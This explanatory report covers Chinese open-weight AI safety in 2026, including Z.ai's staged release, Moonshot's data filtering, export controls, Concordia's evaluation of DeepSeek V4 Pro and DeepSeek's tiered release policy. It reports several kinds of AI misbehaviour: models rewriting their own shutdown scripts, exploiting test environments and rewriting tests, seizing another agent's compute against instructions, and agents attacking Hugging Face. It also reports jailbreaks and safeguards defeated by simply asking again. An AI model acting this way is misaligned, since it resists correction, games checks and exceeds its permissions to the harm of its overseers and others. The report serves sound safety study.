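On 14 August Z.ai said it would delay releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company had deliberately trained this skill by letting the model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. During the delay only selected security partners had full access, while Z.ai tested and strengthened its safeguards. Semafor's *Anticipated release of China’s Z.ai model sparks cybersecurity fears* (2026) gave 28 August as the release date. Z.ai then published the weights under the MIT licence, as DeepSeek had done with R1.

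*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasted this temporary barrier with the permanent one at OpenAI and Anthropic, which make organisations register before using the models most capable of exploiting flaws. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded on 17 August with a warning about open-weight models whose cyber skills are at or near the state of the art. OpenAI competes with Z.ai and so has an interest in that view, but a two-week delay has clear limits. It gives partners time to find and fix flaws in important software, and the developer time to train better refusals. However, users can train the refusals away after release, and most organisations take longer than two weeks to update their systems.

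The delay was still a clear improvement on R1, whose safety evaluation DeepSeek published eight months after the weights. In September, Concordia recorded the delay as a staged release. Concordia was an interested party, since its staff and people from Z.ai wrote a risk framework for open-weight models, published two months later.

Moonshot took the opposite approach to the same danger. On 24 October it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it had removed cyber-related data from the model's training text and reinforcement learning environments. It kept the model's general coding skills. The company planned to publish the weights by 4 November. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), it said it would try to avoid open releases that push forward "the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

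Leaving knowledge out of training should last longer than teaching a finished model to refuse or forget. If the model never learned a skill, an attacker has to teach it from scratch, with suitable data and more computing power. How much protection this gives depends on how far hacking draws on ordinary programming, which K3.1 Pro still does well. Moonshot's limit would also allow the company to publish weights far more capable in cyberattack than any other open model, if the "absolute frontier" includes closed American models. DeepSeek's December release policy compares each candidate with the best open models as well as the leading closed ones.

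In October Concordia AI also reported that ByteDance had set up a safety department and that DeepSeek was working to reduce reward hacking in agents. Reward hacking occurs when a model earns its reward in training without doing what the trainers wanted. For example, a coding agent rewarded when a program passes its tests may learn to rewrite the tests. Open-weight developers are well suited to work on this problem because hardly any users want an agent that cheats on its task, so they have no reason to undo the fix. ByteDance's new department is harder to assess. The AI Safety Commitments of 2024 already called for companies to form specialised teams, and such a team matters for open release only if it can delay or stop a release.

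Chinese courts have also given developers a modest reason to be careful. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, explained that the Supreme People's Court applies a fault-based standard to generative AI software, so a victim must show both harm and fault by the provider. According to the official commentary, the more autonomous a system is, the greater the duty of care its developers and providers have relative to users. An open-weight developer that did no testing before release would presumably be easier to find at fault than one that delayed release, tested the model and published the results.

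### Answers to Western criticism

American officials focused on how Moonshot had built K3. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, claimed that the company had broken US export controls by using Nvidia chips. By late July neither Moonshot nor Nvidia had responded publicly. Semafor's *Chinese open-weight models reignite AI safety debate* reported that Washington had threatened sanctions against Chinese AI companies and Beijing had vowed to retaliate. A ban inside the United States would do little to prevent misuse, because attackers elsewhere could still download the weights.

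The British government's AI Security Institute produced more direct evidence on safeguards. The newsletter AI Under Heaven reported in July that the institute had found users could get round DeepSeek's protections against cyber misuse simply by asking again. This weakness is worse than a vulnerability to elaborate jailbreaks or retraining, because exploiting it takes no skill and no provider can notice the repeated requests when someone runs a private copy of the model.

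Official Chinese replies mostly addressed the critics' motives. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a coordinated slowdown of frontier AI in September, the foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering" and state media called it a "Cold War playbook", according to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026). Xinhua's August commentary attributed Western accusations to "strategic anxiety". It described Chinese models as safe and cited weather warning services in more than 40 countries. Those services show that the models are useful, but they aren't evidence about whether a model will help someone write malware.

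State media also answered the criticism by pointing to American companies' models. Xinhua's *AI '통제 이탈' 논란 속...中 오픈웨이트 모델 존재감 부상* (2026), a report for Korean readers, listed break-ins by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta during security tests. It said that in the OpenAI case, about 1,200 agents that should have had no contact exchanged more than 70,000 messages and documents, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face. It credited OpenAI with solving the case using a Chinese open-weight model, although Hugging Face had said that it used the model itself. The break-ins are fair evidence that closed models can be dangerous in their developers' own hands, but an equally capable open model is no safer, because its users can run it with even fewer checks.

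ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident* found that some Chinese commentators took a patriotic line, blaming dangerous American AI and praising GLM-5.2, while others asked what threat such models posed to Chinese organisations. Companies were more forthcoming in their actions than officials were in their statements. Moonshot and Z.ai both conceded that the critics had identified a real danger, Moonshot by cutting its model's hacking ability and Z.ai by its delay.

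### The export controls and three readings of Beijing's intentions

On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's list of banned and restricted exports. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) counted 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. The draft would ban the export of 14 and require a licence for the other 26. The AI entries cover large language models, agents and computing clusters. Exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malware would be banned, and exports of AI tools that help find software vulnerabilities would be restricted.

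Six days later Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, said the controls would not apply to foreigners who use Chinese models through websites, apps or a developer's programming interface. They cover the transfer of the technology itself, including its deployment on servers overseas. The account also said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed a registration process for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). Treating online use differently from transfer makes sense for safety, because online services keep the developer's guardrails. It makes equal sense for a government that wants to keep control of valuable technology, so the purpose that came first cannot be inferred from this distinction.

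On 29 October, Concordia AI summed up the controls as "not the end of open weight". The two registrations support this reading, since the authorities could have withheld them. In The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke argued more warily that Beijing was not stopping the releases but was making clear that it could.

The Jamestown Foundation sees Beijing moving towards "tiered governance", in which riskier models face stricter rules. The options officials discussed in the summer fit that description, ranging from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable models inside China. The October draft fits too, since it lists banned and restricted technologies separately, but it sorts them by kind. A tiered system for open weights would also need a way to measure how dangerous a particular model is and a threshold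 at which its developer must withhold it.

Graham Webster, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, was more cautious. In Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* he inferred from what officials had allowed that they found the risk of releasing DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 openly to be tolerable, and asked what might change their minds about future models. His view that Beijing has yet to decide best explains why Xi praised open source over the summer while a ministry discussed restricting it. By late October the government had a registration process and a draft list, which is some movement toward Jamestown's position, but it had not published how dangerous a model must be before its open release is prohibited.

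That level matters for models like GLM-5.3, which Z.ai trained specifically to find vulnerabilities, because the draft would require a licence to export AI tools that help find them. If officials treat such a model as a vulnerability-finding tool, its successor may need a licence before anyone abroad can download it. If they instead treat it as a general language model that is also good at hacking, the kind of registration DeepSeek and MiniMax completed may be enough.

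## Concordia AI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro and DeepSeek's release policy, November and December 2026

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Concordia wrote almost nothing about the model itself. On 25 November 2026 it published an 84-page safety evaluation of DeepSeek's flagship open-weight model, V4 Pro, which DeepSeek had paid for. About a week later DeepSeek issued its first public rules on which of its models people may download. Both steps were new for the company. In 2025 DIGITIMES relayed a newspaper report that DeepSeek had quietly completed an evaluation of frontier risks, but the company disclosed nothing about its scope or timing.

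### How Concordia tested the model

Concordia tested V4 Pro 0813, which DeepSeek released on 13 August as the successor to a version from April. According to Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), the evaluators tested the model through its programming interface and judged it only by its answers and actions. They covered cyberattack, biological risk, chemical risk, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and ran tests both with and without guardrails. They compared the model with the April version, Z.ai's GLM 5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) counted 36 evaluations, of which 16 measured what the model can do, 13 what it tends to do, and 7 how well its safeguards withstand attack.

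The runs without guardrails come closest to what people get when they download the weights. They probably still understate the risk of misuse, because black-box tests do not show how the model behaves after someone has retrained it, which can happen quickly. Wright (2026) reports in *Research Sheds New Light On DeepSeek's Safety Risks* that in October an American start-up, Abliteration AI, released a version of a smaller DeepSeek model with its refusals removed, six days after the original appeared.

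Concordia also checked whether test questions had leaked into the training data, and searched the logs for refusals and cheating that could distort the scores. It found few exact shortcuts, but the model tended to look up answers or exploit weaknesses in the test environment instead of solving the problem.

### What Concordia found

V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best closed and the best open-weight models in all five areas. Concordia was most concerned about cyberattacks and biology. The model can help a user find and exploit software vulnerabilities, but it cannot carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. Le Monde Informatique added that the model struggles with attacks that require many steps over a long period.

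On some biology benchmarks, the model scored higher than human experts or other human baselines. It may help people without much training troubleshoot laboratory work or interpret DNA and protein sequences. These results do not establish that it could help with every stage of making a biological weapon. In chemistry, it showed extensive knowledge but was not the strongest model tested.

V4 Pro's attempts at covert manipulation were easier to spot than the April version's. V4 Pro also avoided persuading people on harmful topics much more often than the April version did, though still clearly less often than the other models.

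The jailbreak tests produced the worst results for open release. When attackers adapted their attempts to the model's responses, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area. Guardrails, which downloaded copies lack, improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. If both sets of figures use the same scale, guardrails recovered at most 47.3 of the roughly 65 points lost in the worst case.

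Concordia AI rated the model with guardrails at least as safe as comparable open-weight models. It did not specify in its summary whether those models also had guardrails. If they did not, the comparison overstates the DeepSeek model's relative safety.

### The shutdown test and evaluation awareness

The model showed limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly for long. The most widely reported result concerned a script that would switch the model off once it had finished a task. The model rewrote such scripts to avoid being shut down, doing so in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them.

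Concordia warned that the model had often shown evaluation awareness in this test. *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (Faisal, 2026) reported signs of it in 80% of the runs without guardrails. Only 20% of those runs showed no such sign, so if the rewrite rate describes the same runs, the model appeared to suspect a test in at least half of the rewrites.

This suspicion could distort the result in either direction. A model that thinks it is being watched may behave better than usual, which would make 40% too low. It may also treat the script as part of a puzzle, with no real operator who wants it to stop, which would make 40% too high. The rate among runs without signs of suspicion would help settle this, but Concordia's summary does not include it. Concordia regards the finding as an early warning and advises against using it to predict everyday behaviour.

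Testers cannot easily prevent a model from suspecting a test by making the scenario less alarming. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark that tests models in chat and when controlling robots, the reasoning of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash showed suspicion of a test in 39% of hazardous episodes and 31% of harmless ones.

Fangcun AI, another safety organisation in Beijing, had found something similar in October. It ran 34 safety tests on V4.1-Flash-1017, a cheaper model DeepSeek had released that month, and compared it with models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Wright reported that the model often mistook real users' requests for tests. Fangcun had seen no clear harm from this, but feared that a future model might do damage by mistaking a real environment for an evaluation.

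Fangcun's shutdown test helps to interpret Concordia's. The model Fangcun tested disabled the shutdown script in 39% of runs when it was only warned that it would be stopped, and in 2% to 2.56% when explicitly told to allow the shutdown (Blanco, 2026, *DeepSeek desactiva su propio apagado en 39% de tests*). The closeness of 39% to Concordia's 40% may be a coincidence, since the two organisations tested different models. The drop to about 2% suggests that the model prioritises finishing its task unless told otherwise, which should be easier to correct than a persistent drive to stay switched on. Concordia's summary does not specify what V4 Pro was told about shutdown, and the 40% rate would be much more worrying if V4 Pro had been explicitly told to allow it.

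Fangcun also found that the model did not always follow explicit instructions. In one case, it shut down another agent's work to take that agent's computing power, although its instructions forbade this. Fangcun explained that when a rule prevents the model from finishing a task, "finishing can take priority".

### How far DeepSeek's money matters

Concordia states that it agreed a fee in advance that did not depend on the outcome, and that DeepSeek had no role in designing, running, interpreting or approving the evaluation. Stan (2026) reports in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* that DeepSeek did not answer a request for comment from the *South China Morning Post*. The public therefore has only Concordia's account of the terms.

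Those terms remove the most direct pressure, but DeepSeek still chose its evaluator, and Concordia has reason to want other developers to hire it. An organisation in that position can choose lenient tests or wording even if the client never sees a draft.

The results don't look lenient. A developer would be unlikely to pay for publicity like the 40% figure, and other groups have reached similar conclusions about the safeguards. FAR.AI, an American research group, had earlier called V4 Pro's built-in protections brittle in high-risk areas. Fangcun, like Concordia, found a recent DeepSeek model substantially safer than earlier ones.

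The finding most useful to DeepSeek is that its model is less capable of harm than its rivals. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, offers some support for this, as it estimated that the April version was about eight months behind the frontier. That estimate concerns general ability rather than capacity for harm, and CAISI has an interest in showing that Chinese models lag. Still, two organisations with such different motives are unlikely to make the same mistake.

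The evaluation's timing limited what it could achieve, because people had been able to download V4 Pro 0813 for almost 15 weeks when Concordia published its results. Tencent, by contrast, worked with the safety firms Alice and Fangcun to test its Hy4 model before releasing it.

### DeepSeek's release policy

DeepSeek stated in an earlier description of its models that it publicly released "all model weights" under the MIT licence. On 3 December 2026 it published a 12-page summary of a risk management policy that allows it to withhold some weights. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explained that DeepSeek now evaluates weights separately from its website and programming interface. Approval of a model for online service does not include approval to release its weights.

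The policy covers the same dangers as Concordia's evaluation, with biology and chemistry combined into one of four risk areas. Beijing News listed three questions that evaluators must answer in order: what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in the chosen channel reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Before releasing weights, DeepSeek must repeat the tests without guardrails. The policy's definition of loss of control includes being unable to shut a model down reliably, so it covers a result like Concordia's.

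DeepSeek then compares the model with the strongest open-weight model and with the leading closed ones. It assigns a tier separately in each risk area, because a model that is mediocre overall may be among the best at hacking. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* and Zhidongxi, a Chinese technology news outlet, set out the conditions for releasing weights:

| Tier | The model's level in a risk area | Conditions for releasing the weights |
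|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Analyse the risk against red lines, apply safeguards, consider a staged release, and obtain the ethics committee's approval |
| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | Show a recorded safety margin between the remaining risk and the red line, and obtain the committee's approval |

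The safety margin at L3 is the gap between the risk that remains after all safeguards and the level DeepSeek considers intolerable. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can postpone the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous capability, according to the news site Phoenix (凤凰网), in *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026). Removing the capability resembles what Moonshot did with the hacking data for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

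At L2, DeepSeek prioritises safeguards that still work after release. Of the measures Zhidongxi listed, filtering the training data fits that description best, while licence and usage terms would not deter a criminal.

DeepSeek will also record the marginal risk of each release and its cumulative contribution, which should make a gradual build-up of risk easier to see.

The ethics committee has at least seven members from management and the security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It may invite outside experts. The model card that accompanies each new release must confirm that DeepSeek followed the policy, summarise the results (including any external evaluation) and give the reasons for release.

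DeepSeek makes the familiar argument that publishing weights supports research, innovation and outside inspection. It also argues that users can keep their data on their own machines, and that defences built on open models make society less dependent on any single closed system. The policy treats openness as a benefit to preserve while managing its risks. These are good reasons for releasing most models, but they do not establish how much extra danger the benefits would justify at L3.

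### Which tier would V4 Pro be in?

DeepSeek is not known to have assigned V4 Pro 0813 a tier, so what follows is an inference from Concordia's results. Concordia placed the model below the best open-weight models in every area. If DeepSeek agreed, V4 Pro would be L1 throughout. DeepSeek could then release it without a red-line analysis or a committee vote, despite the 40% result in the shutdown test, because the tiers rank capability and that test measured propensity. (Zhidongxi describes L1 as having lower *risk* than the strongest open model, which might give propensity some weight. The other accounts refer to capability.)

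Judging risk by a model's capability ranking is easier to defend for misuse than for loss of control. An attacker who can already download a stronger model gains little from a weaker one, unless the weaker one is cheaper to run or easier to jailbreak. But the existence of Kimi K3 does not make a company that uses V4 Pro as an agent any safer. If V4 Pro resists shutdown, the company has that problem regardless of the model's ranking. DeepSeek distinguishes between models that can deceive and models that also tend to (Liu, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*), but its tiers make little use of the distinction.

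The safety assessment required at L1 could fill the gap. It covers propensity, and DeepSeek must run it without guardrails, so a tendency to rewrite shutdown scripts should appear in the results. It is unclear whether such a result would stop the release, because DeepSeek has not published the rate of such behavior at which a model fails. Its testers would also have the same difficulty with evaluation awareness as Concordia.

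The tier also depends on the date. When DeepSeek released V4 Pro on 13 August, Z.ai had not yet published the weights of GLM-5.3. V4 Pro might therefore have been L2 in cyberattack on the day of its release and L1 two weeks later, without any change in the model.

### Objections to the policy

The policy's most serious weakness is that its reference points move. If one developer publishes a very dangerous model, the ceiling of L1 rises for DeepSeek, and models that would have needed a red-line analysis no longer do. If several developers adopted similar rules, the least careful of them would in effect set the threshold for all. DeepSeek can reply that withholding a model weaker than one already available would prevent little misuse. But a fixed red line at every tier would still protect better, especially against loss of control.

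ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) pointed out that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement, with no fixed numerical limits, and does not promise to publish its full analysis of safety margins. The lack of fixed limits is understandable, because Concordia's earlier monitoring showed how much a refusal score depends on the choice of questions, and a developer could train a model to pass a known test. The secrecy is harder to justify, since DeepSeek could currently declare almost any margin sufficient. Some details of a dangerous capability should stay private, but DeepSeek could publish the size of the margin and the method behind it without helping an attacker.

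DeepSeek is also responsible for enforcing the policy. It requires the teams that evaluate models to be independent of those that release them, but the committee above them includes people from the model and product teams. Liu doubted whether companies would keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests. Outsiders can at least check the public statement required with each model. The government could provide stronger enforcement if it adopts the tiered rules that the Jamestown Foundation expects.

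### Concordia's three roles

According to ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek's policy refers to red-line categories from version 2.0 of the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which Concordia wrote with Shanghai AI Laboratory. Zhidongxi mentions only that the red-line analysis may draw on leading research in the field. If ChinaTechNews is right, Concordia helped write the standard DeepSeek uses, accepted DeepSeek's money to test a model, and reports on Chinese companies' safety practices in a newsletter many foreigners rely on.

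Much of this overlap exists because few organisations in China have the expertise to do such work. The European AI Office chose Concordia as one of 20 participants in a workshop on the qualifications and independence of outside evaluators. But the overlap makes some criticisms awkward for Concordia. If the red lines proved too loose, saying so would mean criticising its own framework as well as a client. Concordia would also gain influence if DeepSeek's policy became a model for other companies.

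Concordia also has a tie to Z.ai, one of DeepSeek's competitors. Its staff and people from Z.ai published a risk framework for open-weight models in the same month as the evaluation, and Z.ai's GLM 5.3 was among the models Concordia compared with V4 Pro. Nothing in the results suggests that Concordia favoured either company. An evaluator who had no part in the framework and no ties to the developers could repeat the shutdown and jailbreak tests on the public weights without DeepSeek's permission.
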